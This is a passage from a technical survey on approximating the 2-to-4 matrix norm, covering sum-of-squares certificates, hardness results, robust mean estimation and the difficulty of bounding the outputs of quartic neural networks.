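For the four-row matrix from the first section, every Mᵢ has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and M̃ is three times the identity. So K = 3, and the maximum is at most √3, or about 1.73. This is closer to the true value of 1.5 than the flattened eigenvalue of 2. The list bound alone gives √2 · 1.5, or about 2.12, so √K is worth reporting as well.

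The difference is much larger in high dimensions. For rows of length 1 spread evenly over the sphere, the flattened eigenvalue is too large by a factor of (d+2)/3, and √K is too large by the square root of that factor. At d = 4,096, these factors are 1,366 and 37.

### Why it stops at d^(1/8)

The loss comes from replacing the top eigenvalue of M_x by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If all d eigenvalues are about equal, the Frobenius norm is √d times the largest of them. Hopkins and Tiegel point out that this can nearly happen even for the worst x, so a better analysis of the later steps would not improve the exponent. For evenly spread rows, for example, M_x is proportional to I + 2xxᵀ, which has one eigenvalue of 3 and d − 1 eigenvalues of 1. The Frobenius norm of I + 2xxᵀ is √(d+8), so at d = 4,096 this step alone loses a factor of about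 21.

The natural remedy is to use higher powers of the eigenvalues. The Schatten p-norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers, exceeds the top eigenvalue by a factor of at most d^(1/p). A method that could certify this bound would have a norm factor of d^(1/(4p)). For d = 4,096, that would be 1.68 at p = 4 and 1.19 at p = 12. A p of about log d would give a constant factor in every dimension. But the proof for p = 2 does not seem to extend to larger p, because it relies on every term in ‖M_x‖_F² being a square. For p = 4, the sum contains products such as (aᵢ·aⱼ)(aⱼ·aₖ)(aₖ·aₗ)(aₗ·aᵢ), which can be negative.

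Taking products of copies does not improve the algorithm's d^(1/8) factor either, although it turns any constant factor into one close to 1. A product of k copies has d^k columns, so the algorithm's factor for it is d^(k/8), and taking the k-th root gives d^(1/8) again.

The method also doesn't carry over to the best separable state problem. Hopkins and Tiegel use the symmetry of the fourth-moment tensor, which stays the same when its four slots are rearranged, and a general measurement doesn't have this symmetry. The known reductions from best separable state to the 2-to-4 norm lose too much to help.

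### The sum-of-squares version

The same argument gives a degree-four SoS certificate that the maximum is at most √K. It starts from the identity

Σⱼₖ (√K·xⱼxₖ − (M_x)ⱼₖ)² = K‖x‖⁴ − 2√K·f(x) + ‖M_x‖_F².

The left-hand side is a sum of squares of quadratic polynomials. The other ingredient is the difference K‖x‖⁴ − ‖M_x‖_F², which equals

Σᵢ (aᵢ·x)² · (μᵢ‖x‖² − xᵀMᵢx) + ‖x‖² · (K‖x‖² − xᵀM̃x).

Each of the larger brackets is a quadratic form with no negative eigenvalues, so it is a sum of squares, and so is its product with another sum of squares. Adding the two expressions cancels ‖M_x‖_F² and leaves 2√K·(√K‖x‖⁴ − f(x)), which is therefore also a sum of squares.

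The best degree-four certificate therefore proves a bound no larger than √K, which is at most √d times the true maximum. So the simplest level of the SoS hierarchy approximates the norm within a factor of d^(1/8) on every matrix. It may do better, because it chooses among all certificates of this degree, including ones unrelated to M̃. For d = 4,096, finding the best certificate means solving a semidefinite program whose matrix has about 8.4 million rows, while computing K takes only eigenvalues of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Hopkins and Tiegel need the SoS form because algorithms for estimation from corrupted data can use it directly.

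### The factors compared

The table assumes that n has been reduced to about d² and leaves out constants.

| Method | Norm factor | Norm factor at d = 4,096 | Value factor at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened eigenvalue | d^(1/4) | 8 | 4,096 |
| Singular vector and longest row | d^(1/4) | 8 | 4,096 |
| Singular vector and all rows | d^(1/6) | 4 | 256 |
| Partial contractions | d^(1/8) | 2.83 | 64 |

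The newest method has better constants. Its factor is exactly d^(1/8), while the method in the third row has an extra factor of 2^(1/3), which increases a factor of 4 to about 5, and another constant from the row reduction.

But for matrices with few rows, the older method still has the better guarantee. The factor 2^(1/3)·n^(1/12) is below d^(1/8) whenever n is less than d^(3/2)/16, which is 16,384 rows at d = 4,096. Hopkins and Tiegel focus on n ≥ d² because applications to data usually fall in that range.

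For the 2-to-q norm with a larger even q, their factor is d^(1/4 − 1/(2q)). At q = 6 this is d^(1/6), compared with d^(1/5) for the list of rows. Both exponents approach 1/4 as q grows.

A better norm algorithm would also detect smaller gaps in graph expansion, but for this problem the general method is weaker than a specialized one. Hopkins and Tiegel's approximation factor is enough to detect non-expanding sets of measure about d^(−1/2), where d is the dimension of the graph's top eigenspace. Barak, Kelner and Steurer had already detected larger sets, of measure d^(−1/3), by using properties of these eigenspaces that a general matrix lacks. At d = 4,096, the two measures are 1/64 and 1/16.

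### Constant factors in exponential time

A search over points on the unit sphere can approximate the maximum 4-norm, N, within a factor of 2. Some set of at most 5^d points on the sphere has a point within distance 1/2 of every unit vector. If B is the largest 4-norm among these points, the triangle inequality gives N ≤ B + N/2, so N ≤ 2B. For d = 4,096, the bound 5^d has more than 2,800 digits.

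Barak and colleagues give an algorithm for the 2-to-q norm whose running time is exponential in n^(2/q), or √n for the 2-to-4 norm. The algorithm decides whether the largest ratio of expectation 4-norm to 2-norm in a subspace is above C or below some smaller constant c. As the first section showed, a large subspace must contain a spiky vector, and in d dimensions the largest ratio is at least √d/n^(1/4). If d is more than C²√n, the ratio must therefore be above C, and no search is needed. When n is a million and C = 3, for example, this covers every subspace of more than 9,000 dimensions. Otherwise d is at most C²√n, so searching the subspace takes time exponential in √n.

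When n = d^(q/2), the range that matters most, the exponent n^(2/q) equals d, so the algorithm does not improve on brute force. The theorem measures the norm relative to A's smallest nonzero singular value because the dimension argument compares the q-norm of Ax with the length of Ax, not the length of x. A projector preserves lengths on the subspace it projects onto, so the algorithm works well for graphs. Barak and colleagues use it with a large q to detect small non-expanding sets in subexponential time, which roughly matches an earlier algorithm by Arora, Barak and Steurer.

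### Between polynomial and exponential time

Bhattiprolu and colleagues give a method that covers the range between the two extremes. For any α between 0 and 1, it achieves a norm factor of about d^((1−α)/4) in time exp(d^α), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

| α | Norm factor | At d = 4,096 | d^α at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d^(1/4) | 8 | 1 |
| 1/2 | d^(1/8) | 2.83 | 64 |
| 3/4 | d^(1/16) | 1.68 | 512 |
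| 1 | constant | constant | 4,096 |

Before May 2026, achieving a factor of d^(1/8) for matrices with d² rows took time exp(√d). Hopkins and Tiegel made the algorithms with running time exp(d^α) obsolete for α up to 1/2, but a factor below d^(1/8) still requires α above 1/2.

The method applies to every quartic form, not only those that come from matrices. It replaces f by a power of f with degree k, bounds that power by an eigenvalue of its flattened matrix, and takes the corresponding root. Raising the degree helps because a product of k different variables can be written in k! orders. Each order has its own entry in the matrix, and spreading a coefficient over all these entries keeps the eigenvalues small.

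A term such as x₁^k has only one ordering, so its coefficient cannot be spread across different orderings. The usual fix gives each of the k factors its own copy of the variables, but this increases the number of variables from d to kd, which exactly cancels the advantage. Bhattiprolu and colleagues found a weaker separation that needs only 2d variables. They also leave a quadratic piece of the polynomial intact, since the quadratic problem is easy, and this reduces the value factor from (d/k)² to d/k. The final algorithm computes top eigenvectors of d^(O(k)) matrices of size d-by-d without solving the semidefinite program.

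Jeronimo and colleagues gave a new proof of the d/k guarantee in August 2026. They choose the quadratic piece with the largest pseudo-expectation of a high power, then round it with an eigenvalue computation. *Hardness of Approximation for Polynomial Optimization over Sphere* (2026), a November paper on linear-programming relaxations, cites this proof as recovering the general guarantee.

### Arbitrary quartic forms

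The best polynomial-time value factor for a general quartic form is d/log d, up to a constant. He, Li and Zhang first obtained a factor of d, and Anthony So then improved it by a factor of log d by reducing the problem to estimating the diameter of a convex body. For d = 4,096, d/log d is about 341, taking logarithms to base 2. Sums of fourth powers now have a much better value factor of 64 at the same d.

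In 2016, Bhattiprolu and colleagues remarked that the best guarantee then known for the 2-to-4 norm made no use of the special form of its polynomial, and they asked whether an algorithm could exploit that form. Hopkins and Tiegel later gave an algorithm that does.

Besides the factor of about √d for forms without negative coefficients, Ghosh records a value factor of about √m for forms with only m terms, which is better than d when m is below d². A form in 4,096 variables can have about 10¹³ terms, but one with only 10,000 terms has a value factor of about 100. For arbitrary forms, a fixed number of SoS rounds cannot do better than about √d, because it does no better on forms with random coefficients, so the factor for this method lies between √d and d.

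### When the additive guarantee is informative

The additive algorithm of Barak and colleagues has an error of at most ε·σ²r² and takes time n^(O(log n/ε²)). *Estimating operator norms using covering nets* shows how enumeration alone can give guarantees of this kind. Written in terms of partial contractions, the idea is that

M_x/(σ²r²) = Σ pᵢ · (aᵢaᵢᵀ/r²), where pᵢ = (aᵢ·x)²/σ².

The weights pᵢ sum to at most 1, and no matrix aᵢaᵢᵀ/r² has an eigenvalue above 1. So M_x/(σ²r²) is like an average of bounded matrices, and a random sample of about (log d)/ε² rows approximates it to within ε, however many rows there are. An algorithm can go through all samples of that size, discard those that no x could have produced, and report the largest eigenvalue among the rest.

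The result is informative if σ²r² is not much larger than the maximum itself. Steinberg's two test vectors show that the maximum is at least r⁴ and at least σ⁴/n, so σ²r² exceeds it by a factor of at most

σ²/r² or nr²/σ², whichever is smaller.

The first ratio is small if no direction has much more weight than the longest row alone, for example when the rows are nearly perpendicular. The second is small if nearly all the rows have about the same length and lie along one line. In both cases σ²r² is already a fair estimate of the maximum, and the algorithm makes it precise. For the four-row matrix, σ²r² is 2 and the maximum is 1.5, so ε = 0.1 gives an error of at most 13%.

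Most large matrices are between these extremes. For Gaussian rows with n at least d², Bhattiprolu and colleagues calculate that σ²r² is about d times the maximum. For evenly spread rows at d = 4,096, the factor is 1,366, so ε would have to be 1/1,366 to reduce the error to the size of the maximum. Then 1/ε² is nearly 1.9 million, which makes the algorithm far slower than searching the entire sphere.

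### The gap between algorithms and hardness

The hardness results rule out only approximation factors far smaller than d^(1/8). P ≠ NP alone rules out only factors extremely close to 1, while the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis rules out every constant factor. The reduction from 3-SAT by Barak and colleagues rules out exp((log n)^ε) for every ε between 0 and 1/2, which grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false, but their argument also works under the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, as explained earlier.

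Neither these results nor the SoS lower bounds rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with a factor of d^ε for every ε > 0. Hopkins and Tiegel say such an algorithm would be a major breakthrough, because it would give similarly strong approximations for small-set expansion. No published polynomial-time algorithm appears to have improved on d^(1/8) between May and early December 2026.

The hardness results describe only what happens as matrices grow without limit, so they give no information about a matrix of moderate size. For example, applying the formula 2^(√(log n)), with logarithms to base 2, to a matrix with d = 4,096 columns and n = d² rows would wrongly rule out every factor below about 30. Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm achieves d^(1/8), which is about 2.83 for this matrix. The formula falls below d^(1/8) only when d exceeds 2¹²⁸.

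The reductions also cannot fit a hard formula into a matrix this small. The lifted matrix for a quantum proof system with m-dimensional proofs has about 2m² columns, so 4,096 columns allow an m of about 45. For a formula with N variables, the constant-gap reduction needs log₂ m to be at least about √N. N is therefore at most around 30, and a laptop can try all 2³⁰ settings. Even then, a single copy of the matrix separates the two cases by a factor of only 1.07. Guth and colleagues similarly note that, for matrices used in practice, the known factors are small even though they grow as a power of the dimension.

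## Random and structured matrices, where certificates work

The hardness theorems concern the most difficult matrices of each size, and many others are much easier. Degree-four SoS certificates bound the 2-to-4 norm within the same constant factor in every dimension for matrices with independent random entries, for a family built from polynomials on the Boolean cube, and for data drawn from many standard distributions.

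### Independent random entries

Suppose the entries of A are independent random signs or standard Gaussians. With expectation norms for the output, the quartic form is the average of (aᵢ·x)⁴ over the rows aᵢ. For a fixed unit vector x, each aᵢ·x behaves roughly like a standard Gaussian, whose average fourth power is 3. For any matrix whose rows have Euclidean norm √d, the maximum of the quartic form over unit vectors cannot be much below 3, because the average of (aᵢ·x)⁴ over all unit vectors x is 3d/(d+2).

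But the maximizing x can depend on A and point along one of the rows. That row has length about √d, so it adds about d²/n to the average, while the other rows still contribute about 3. For d = 1,000, the extra term is about 0.01 with 100 million rows, 1 with a million rows and 100 with 10,000 rows. With far fewer than d² rows, the norm is large, so no valid certificate could give a constant bound.

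Barak and colleagues prove that, for large matrices of this kind, the degree-four SoS bound is within a constant factor of the true maximum for any number of rows. The maximum is at least about 3 + c₁d²/n, and the SoS bound is at most 3 + c₂·max(d/√n, d²/n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The ratio of the bound to the maximum therefore approaches 1 as n/d² grows. The constant bound in the paper's introduction requires about d² log d rows, but the full theorem needs only about d².

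The proof starts from the flattened quadratic form, which averages (aᵢᵀZaᵢ)² over the rows for a symmetric table Z. For Gaussian rows, its expected value is

2‖Z‖² + (tr Z)²,

where ‖Z‖² is the sum of the squared entries and tr Z is the sum of the diagonal. As before, the identity matrix spoils the plain eigenvalue bound (at Z = I/√d the expected value is d + 2), and the remedy is a better matrix for the same quartic form. Here one can replace (tr Z)² by ‖Z‖², since the two agree whenever Z = xxᵀ. The expected value becomes 3‖Z‖², which gives the bound 3. The quadratic form acts on d(d+1)/2 dimensions, so it takes a number of rows well above d² to bring the actual average close to its expected value for every Z at once.

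For Gaussian rows, one can carry out this argument without a semidefinite program by subtracting a suitable multiple of (tr Z)² − ‖Z‖² from the flattened form and computing the top eigenvalue of the result.

Random instances of other problems can be much harder to certify. *Tight Lower Bounds for Planted Clique in the Degree-4 SOS Program* (2015) contrasts the norm with the largest clique in a random graph on v vertices, where each pair is joined with probability 1/2. That clique has about 2 log₂ v vertices, but degree-four SoS cannot prove any bound below √v, up to logarithmic factors. For a million vertices, 2 log₂ v is about 40 and √v is 1,000.

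### Low-degree polynomials on the cube

The second family has nothing random about it. Take all polynomials g of degree at most k in m variables w₁, …, w_m that are each +1 or −1. Listing the values of g at all 2^m points gives a vector, and these vectors form a subspace. In expectation norms, Barak and colleagues show that degree-four SoS certifies the inequality

E g⁴ ≤ 9^k · (E g²)²,

where E is the average over the cube. The fourth power of the subspace's 2-to-4 norm is therefore at most 9^k, and the norm is at most 9^(k/4). For k = 2 the value bound is 81, even when m = 1,000 and the subspace has 500,501 dimensions. Some exponential growth in k is unavoidable. The polynomial (1+w₁)(1+w₂)…(1+w_k) equals 2^k on a fraction 2^(−k) of the cube and 0 elsewhere, so its ratio of E g⁴ to (E g²)² is 2^k.

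The inequality itself is a classical one, and the proof goes by induction on the number of variables. It is easier to prove a more general statement about two polynomials g and h of degrees k and l:

E g²h² ≤ 9^((k+l)/2) · E g² · E h².

1. If g or h is constant, the two averages multiply exactly, and the inequality holds.
2. Otherwise, separate out the last variable by writing g = g₀ + w_m g₁ and h = h₀ + w_m h₁. The degrees of g₁ and h₁ are at most k − 1 and l − 1.
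3. Expand g²h². Odd powers of w_m average to zero, which leaves the average of g₀²h₀² + g₁²h₁² + g₀²h₁² + g₁²h₀² + 4g₀g₁h₀h₁.
4. The last term is at most 2g₀²h₁² + 2g₁²h₀², because the difference is 2(g₀h₁ − g₁h₀)². The total is therefore at most the average of g₀²h₀² + g₁²h₁² + 3g₀²h₁² + 3g₁²h₀².
5. Apply the induction hypothesis to each term. In the terms with a factor of 3, one polynomial has lost a degree, so the constant is smaller by a factor of √9 = 3, which cancels the 3.
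6. The sum is then at most 9^((k+l)/2) · (E g₀² + E g₁²)(E h₀² + E h₁²), and the brackets equal E g² and E h².

Setting h = g gives the result. The proof uses no inequality except that squares are nonnegative, so it is already a sum-of-squares certificate in the coefficients of g.

### The unique games that turned out to be easy

The same certificates also worked on the unique games that researchers then considered most likely to be hard. These games start from a noisy cube, a graph that joins each string of signs to copies with a few random signs flipped. The graph's top eigenvectors are low-degree polynomials, so the hypercontractive inequality implies that its small sets expand. Therefore, no labelling of the games satisfies many constraints.

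These are the games mentioned earlier that eight rounds of SoS solve and weaker semidefinite programs do not. The eight rounds prove that no labelling satisfies more than 1% of the constraints. Barak and colleagues showed this by rewriting each step of the known proof that the games have no good labelling with sums of squares. One step, the invariance principle, compares how a polynomial behaves under two kinds of random input. Its usual proof relies on functions that are far from being low-degree polynomials, so they substituted a weaker version that compares only fourth moments.

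At the time, this counted as evidence against the Unique Games Conjecture. The best algorithms for unique games used semidefinite hierarchies, and these games were the only known evidence that polynomial-time versions of those algorithms would fail. Without that evidence, it was conceivable that eight rounds of SoS solved every unique game. The proof of the conjecture in October 2026 rules this out if P ≠ NP, in which case there must be other games that SoS fails to solve in any fixed number of rounds.

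Anyone who constructs a hard instance also has to prove that it has no good solution, and if the proof uses only simple inequalities, SoS can find that proof. The old games had this weakness, and other hand-built examples may have it too.

### Certified moments of data

When the rows of A are data points with mean zero, the averaged quartic form is the data's fourth moment in the direction x. A distribution has a certified fourth-moment bound B⁴ if B⁴‖x‖⁴ minus this moment is a sum of squares. A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails in every direction decay at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) proved in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* that every sub-Gaussian distribution has such a bound with a constant B, and similar bounds for all higher even moments. Unlike the theorem about independent entries,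 this result allows the coordinates of a data point to depend on one another. Specialists had commonly expected some sub-Gaussian distributions to have no certificates.

The proof shows that the certificates exist without constructing them. By duality, it is enough to bound the pseudo-expectation of the average fourth power for a large sample. This quantity has degree four in the data, but Hölder's inequality reduces the problem to linear functions, because the 4-norm of a list y is the maximum of Σ wᵢ³yᵢ over lists w with 4-norm 1. By a theorem of Michel Talagrand, the expected maximum of a family of linear functions is at most a constant factor larger for sub-Gaussian data than for Gaussian data. The bound therefore follows from the Gaussian case, which was already known.

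Exponential distributions have heavier tails, so this theorem doesn't cover them. Storozhenko's *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) covers every distribution with a density e^(−V) for some convex function V. These include exponential distributions and uniform distributions on convex bodies. For fourth moments, the certificate follows quickly from an inequality of Letwin. If X has mean zero and identity covariance matrix, the variance of XᵀZX is at most 8‖Z‖² for every symmetric table Z. Both sides are quadratic in Z, so their difference is a sum of squares. Setting Z = xxᵀ and adding the squared mean of (X·x)², which is 1, gives a certified bound of 9. No smaller constant works, since an exponential variable shifted to mean zero has a fourth moment of exactly 9. Storozhenko's main theorem extends the result to all even moments.

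### Estimating a mean from corrupted data

Statisticians want these certificates to help them handle corrupted data. In robust mean estimation, the task is to estimate a distribution's mean from a sample after an adversary has inspected it and replaced a fraction ε of its points with arbitrary ones.

Moment bounds limit how far losing genuine points can shift the sample mean. If the fourth moment in every direction is at most 1, then the average of any ε fraction of the genuine points is within ε^(−1/4) of the true mean. Losing those points therefore shifts the sample mean by only about ε · ε^(−1/4) = ε^(3/4). With a bound on second moments alone, the shift can be about √ε.

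An algorithm can search for a set of points that has bounded fourth moments and agrees with the data on all but a fraction ε of the points. This set shares at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of its points with the original sample, so the two means are close. An efficient version of the search needs an SoS certificate of the moment bound, and its error is about B·ε^(3/4), where B⁴ is the certified bound.

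If we know only that a distribution's fourth moments are at most 1, Hopkins and Tiegel's certificate gives B = d^(1/8). The error is then about ε^(3/4)·d^(1/8), which is below √ε when ε is less than 1/√d. The best earlier efficient methods achieved the smaller of √ε and ε^(3/4)·√d, and the second is smaller only when ε is below 1/d². The table shows the errors for d = 4,096, leaving out constants.

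| Corrupted fraction ε | √ε | ε^(3/4)·d^(1/8) | Best possible, ε^(3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.224 | 0.299 | 0.106 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.0056 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.0028 | 0.0010 |

The crossover is at ε = 1/64, or about 1.6%. In a million dimensions it is at 0.1%, so the improvement matters mainly for data with very little corruption.

For general sub-Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain an error of about ε^(1−1/m) in polynomial time, for any fixed even m. The best previous guarantee was √ε. Larger m requires more data. Lower bounds for several broad classes of algorithms, including SoS, suggest that an efficient method with error ε^(1−1/t) needs a number of samples that grows like d raised to a constant multiple of t.

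### When only a few moments are bounded

The factor d^(1/8) would disappear if every distribution with bounded fourth moments had a constant-factor certificate, but the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis (SSEH) implies that some have none. *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) shows that assuming bounds on more moments does not help, as long as the number of moments is fixed. For example, under the SSEH, no efficient algorithm can distinguish data whose first 100 moments are all of Gaussian size from data with a very large fourth moment, unless P = NP.

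Their proof adds a smoothing step to the reduction of Barak and colleagues. A sum of independent copies of a random variable illustrates the effect. If the variable has mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment κ, the sum of t copies divided by √t has fourth moment 3 + (κ − 3)/t. The fourth moment therefore moves close to the Gaussian value of 3 when κ is moderate, but remains large when κ is huge.

This is compatible with the theorem on sub-Gaussian data, which assumes bounds on moments of every order. Diakonikolas and colleagues remark that bounds on moments up to order about d, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough. If the SSEH is true, the number of bounded moments needed for constant-factor certificates for all such distributions must therefore grow with the dimension, but possibly much more slowly than d.

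Estimating the mean may not be hard even when certifying moments is, because an algorithm might find the mean without certifying anything. Hopkins and Tiegel mention that efficient algorithms already beat the usual √ε barrier in one such setting, where the analyst knows that the covariance of the uncorrupted data is the identity. Even for Gaussian data, certifying a standard condition for robust estimation appears to be harder than estimating the mean.

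Hopkins and Li do give one reduction to estimation itself, but it assumes resilience instead of moment bounds. Resilience means that discarding any small fraction of the distribution barely moves the mean. The reduction also needs a stronger form of the SSEH, in which the problem stays hard even if the graph has only one small non-expanding set and every set of the same size disjoint from it expands well. Hopkins and Li know of no algorithm that refutes this form, but nobody seems to have studied it before.

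A common alternative is to prove lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data. That approach cannot work for distributions with a fixed number of bounded moments, because a simple algorithm gets the optimal error from polynomially many such averages, although its only known implementations take exponential time to process them. So the evidence that moment bounds alone are not enough for efficient robust estimation comes mostly from the failure of one method, though that method gives the best general results.

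### Random problems that may be hard

Constant-factor approximation is not hard on average for matrices with independent sign or Gaussian entries, because certificates already work on them. The known lower bounds for random matrices concern related measures of how spread out a vector is.

*Certifying Euclidean Sections and Finding Planted Sparse Vectors* (2024) defines a subspace as spread if each of its vectors keeps at least a fixed share of its length after any t coordinates are removed. A subspace can be spread even when the 2-to-4 norm is large. For the earlier random matrix with d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, and a vector x along one of its rows, the average fourth power of the entries of Ax is about 103, but the largest entry accounts for only about 9% of the squared length of Ax.

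*On the well-spread property and its relation to linear regression* (2022) uses the SoS bound on the 2-to-4 norm to certify spread when n is at least about d². For n far below d², it gives strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify that a Gaussian matrix is spread with t proportional to n. The evidence comes from the low-degree method, a heuristic based on whether low-degree polynomials in the data can distinguish two random models.

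Weaker guarantees can be certified for larger subspaces. One such guarantee bounds the distortion, the ratio of 2-norm to 1-norm in Bhattiprolu's hardness theorem, measured here in expectation norms. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) certifies that random subspaces of dimension up to nearly √n·Δ² have distortion at most Δ, and low-degree lower bounds nearly match this dimension.

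Distortion may be even harder to approximate when a random subspace has hidden structure. Bhattiprolu's reduction in *Inapproximability of L1->L2 Subspace Distortion* also produces a fairly simple distribution over random subspaces whose distortion should be very hard to approximate, assuming it is hard to find a hidden vector with entries of equal magnitude in a random subspace. None of these results transfers directly to the 2-to-4 norm, and there appears to be no comparable lower bound for that norm on natural random matrices.

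### Applying a certificate to a given matrix

A theorem about random matrices does not by itself bound the norm of any particular matrix. In a Gaussian matrix with d = 1,000 and a million rows, making one row ten times longer raises the largest average fourth power from a small constant to about 10,000, even though the other 999,999 rows are unchanged.

A certificate avoids this problem because anyone can check it for the given matrix, however that matrix was produced. In the theorems above, "with high probability" refers to the chance that the algorithm finds a small bound. The bound it reports is always valid, so for the altered matrix it would have to be at least about 10,000.

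A large upper bound means either that the norm is large or that the certificate is weak, and finding a unit vector that achieves a large value can help to tell which. If the certificate gives 12 and some unit vector achieves 4, the maximum for that matrix is known to within a factor of 3, even if the problem is intractable for the worst matrices of the same size.

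## What the results mean for bounding the output of quartic networks

Any matrix A can be turned into a network whose largest output over unit-length inputs is the fourth power of A's 2-to-4 norm. The network has d inputs, and its first layer has n squaring units, one for each row aᵢ of A, which compute (aᵢ·x)². A second layer squares each of these values, and the output unit adds the results to give the quartic form f(x) = Σ (aᵢ·x)⁴. The weights are the entries of A and some ones and zeros, so the network is about as easy to write down as the matrix.

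Suppose a procedure takes the weights of any such network and returns an upper bound at most c times the true largest output on the unit sphere. The fourth root of that bound approximates the norm within a factor of c^(1/4). So if no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the norm within a factor of 2, for example, then no polynomial-time procedure bounds the largest output of every such network within a factor of 16.

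Two stacked bilinear layers can compute the same function. In the notation of Pearce and colleagues, a bilinear layer multiplies Wx and Vx entry by entry and then applies a matrix P. In the first layer, W = V = A and P is the identity. In the second, W and V are the identity and P is a single row of ones. With the four-row matrix from the first section as A, the network takes a two-dimensional input and outputs 1.5 whenever that input has length 1.

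### The exact claim

The hardness results apply to procedures that can read all the weights and must work for every network in a family whose widths grow without limit. The procedures must bound the output over the whole domain to within a multiplicative factor. The assumption needed to prove hardness depends on the domain and on how precise the bound must be.

| What no polynomial-time procedure can do for every network | Domain | Assumption |
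|---|---|---|
| Bound the output within a factor of about 1 + 1/√d, up to logarithms | Unit sphere | P ≠ NP |
| Bound the output within any constant factor | Unit sphere | P ≠ NP and the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, or a strong enough lower bound for 3-SAT |
| Bound the output within exp((log n)^ε), for any ε below 1/2 | Unit sphere | The Satisfiability Hypothesis (originally the Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted) |
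| Bound the output within any constant factor | Box with every input between −1 and 1 | P ≠ NP |
| Decide whether one output ever exceeds another | Unit sphere | P ≠ NP |

The second row needs a lower bound for 3-SAT that exceeds exp(N^γ) for some γ above 1/2, as explained earlier. For the third row, Barak and colleagues assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis has since been refuted, so their reduction needs another assumption, such as Stearns and Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis. The last two rows need only P ≠ NP, and the next two subsections explain why.

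The networks built from matrices are a special case, because every output weight is positive and each second-layer unit takes input from only one first-layer unit. Hardness for this case implies hardness for the general problem of networks with two squaring layers. The algorithms do not carry over to the general problem, and the best known approximation factors for arbitrary quartic forms are much worse than those for sums of fourth powers.

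### Biases, residual connections and several outputs

Allowing biases can't remove the hardness, because a procedure for networks with biases must also handle networks whose biases are all zero. It does make the known algorithms less useful. Pearce and colleagues absorb biases into the weights by adding an extra input that always equals 1, and the same method turns any quartic network with biases into a quartic form in d + 1 variables. But the original inputs, once rescaled, fill only a thin slice of the unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions, so the maximum over the whole sphere can give a loose bound. For example, the network that computes (x₁² + … + x_d² − 1)² outputs zero for every x of length 1. With the extra input t, it becomes (x₁² + … + x_d² − t²)², whose maximum on the unit sphere is 1. The vectors (x, 1) have length √2, so even exact maximization gives a bound of (√2)⁴ · 1 = 4 on the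 network's output.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, don't make the output easier to bound either. The embedding can place x in the first d coordinates of a wider vector and set the rest to zero. The first layer writes its n squares into n of the zero coordinates, the second layer writes the sum of their squares into another, and the output reads only that last coordinate. If the domain also allows nonzero values in the extra coordinates, multiplying the first layer's squares by a large constant makes their effect negligible.

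A classifier outputs one score for each class, and users want to know whether the top class can change. This depends on the difference between two scores, and the clique theorem of Motzkin and Straus shows that deciding it is NP-hard. Given a graph with d vertices, let the first score be the sum of 2xᵢ²xⱼ² over the edges, and let the second be τ(x₁² + … + x_d²)², which equals τ on the unit sphere. Two bilinear layers can compute both. The first score has maximum 1 − 1/ω on the sphere, where ω is the size of the largest clique. If τ is halfway between 1 − 1/k and 1 − 1/(k+1), the first score exceeds the second somewhere on the sphere exactly when the graph has a clique of k + 1 vertices.

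The scores in these instances are nearly tied. For k = 20, the maximum of the first score is either at most 0.950 or at least 0.952. This argument does not apply to a procedure that may answer "undecided" whenever the scores come within 1% of each other.

### Balls and boxes

Maximizing the output over a ball centred at the origin is as hard as maximizing it over the unit sphere, because the maximum over a ball of radius r is r⁴ times the maximum over the sphere. A ball centred at another point x₀ is at least as hard in the worst case, since biases can make the network compute Σ (aᵢ·(x − x₀))⁴.

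For one fixed network, though, bounding the output over a small ball is much easier than over the sphere. Let N⁴ be the largest output of f on the sphere, let x₀ have length 1, and consider inputs x₀ + εu with u of length at most 1. Expanding f gives five terms, with powers of ε from 0 to 4. The first three form a quadratic function of u, which standard methods can maximize exactly over a ball. By the tensor bound from the section on NP-hardness, the other two add up to at most (4ε³ + ε⁴)N⁴, which is 0.41% of N⁴ at ε = 0.1. N⁴ is unknown during verification, but even with an estimate 64 times too large, the bound on these two terms is below 0.03% of N⁴ at ε = 0.01.

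The proven hardness results are stronger when the inputs lie in a box than when they lie on a sphere. If each input ranges from −1 to 1, the largest output is the fourth power of the ∞-to-4 norm. This norm falls in the third row of the earlier table of p-to-q norms, where approximation within every constant factor is NP-hard. Most work on verifying image classifiers uses boxes, because a box describes a limit on how much each pixel may change.

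### Guarantees that remain possible

The hardness results still allow loose bounds, and a loose bound can be enough. If the safety limit is 1,000 and a certificate gives an upper bound of 640, the network is safe whether its true maximum is 600 or 10. The eigenvalue and SoS methods of the previous sections give valid bounds of this kind. The additive algorithm of Barak and colleagues can also be used and is informative when σ²r² is close to the largest output.

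The problem is also tractable when the output depends on only k directions in the input space, however many inputs there are. One then needs to search only the unit sphere in k dimensions. Some set of at most 21^k points on it includes a point within distance 0.1 of every unit vector, and the largest output among these points is within a factor of 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.52, of the true maximum. This takes about 4 million evaluations for k = 5, but about 1.7 × 10¹³ for k = 10.

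Exact answers are possible for small k too. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) computes the exact distance from an input to the nearest point where two scores tie. At that point, the line back to the input is perpendicular to the surface where the scores tie, which gives d + 1 polynomial equations in d + 1 unknowns. The method starts from a simpler system with known solutions, deforms it into the one to be solved, and tracks every complex solution. The closest real solution gives the distance. With a constant limit in place of the rival score, the same method tests whether an output stays below that limit throughout a ball.

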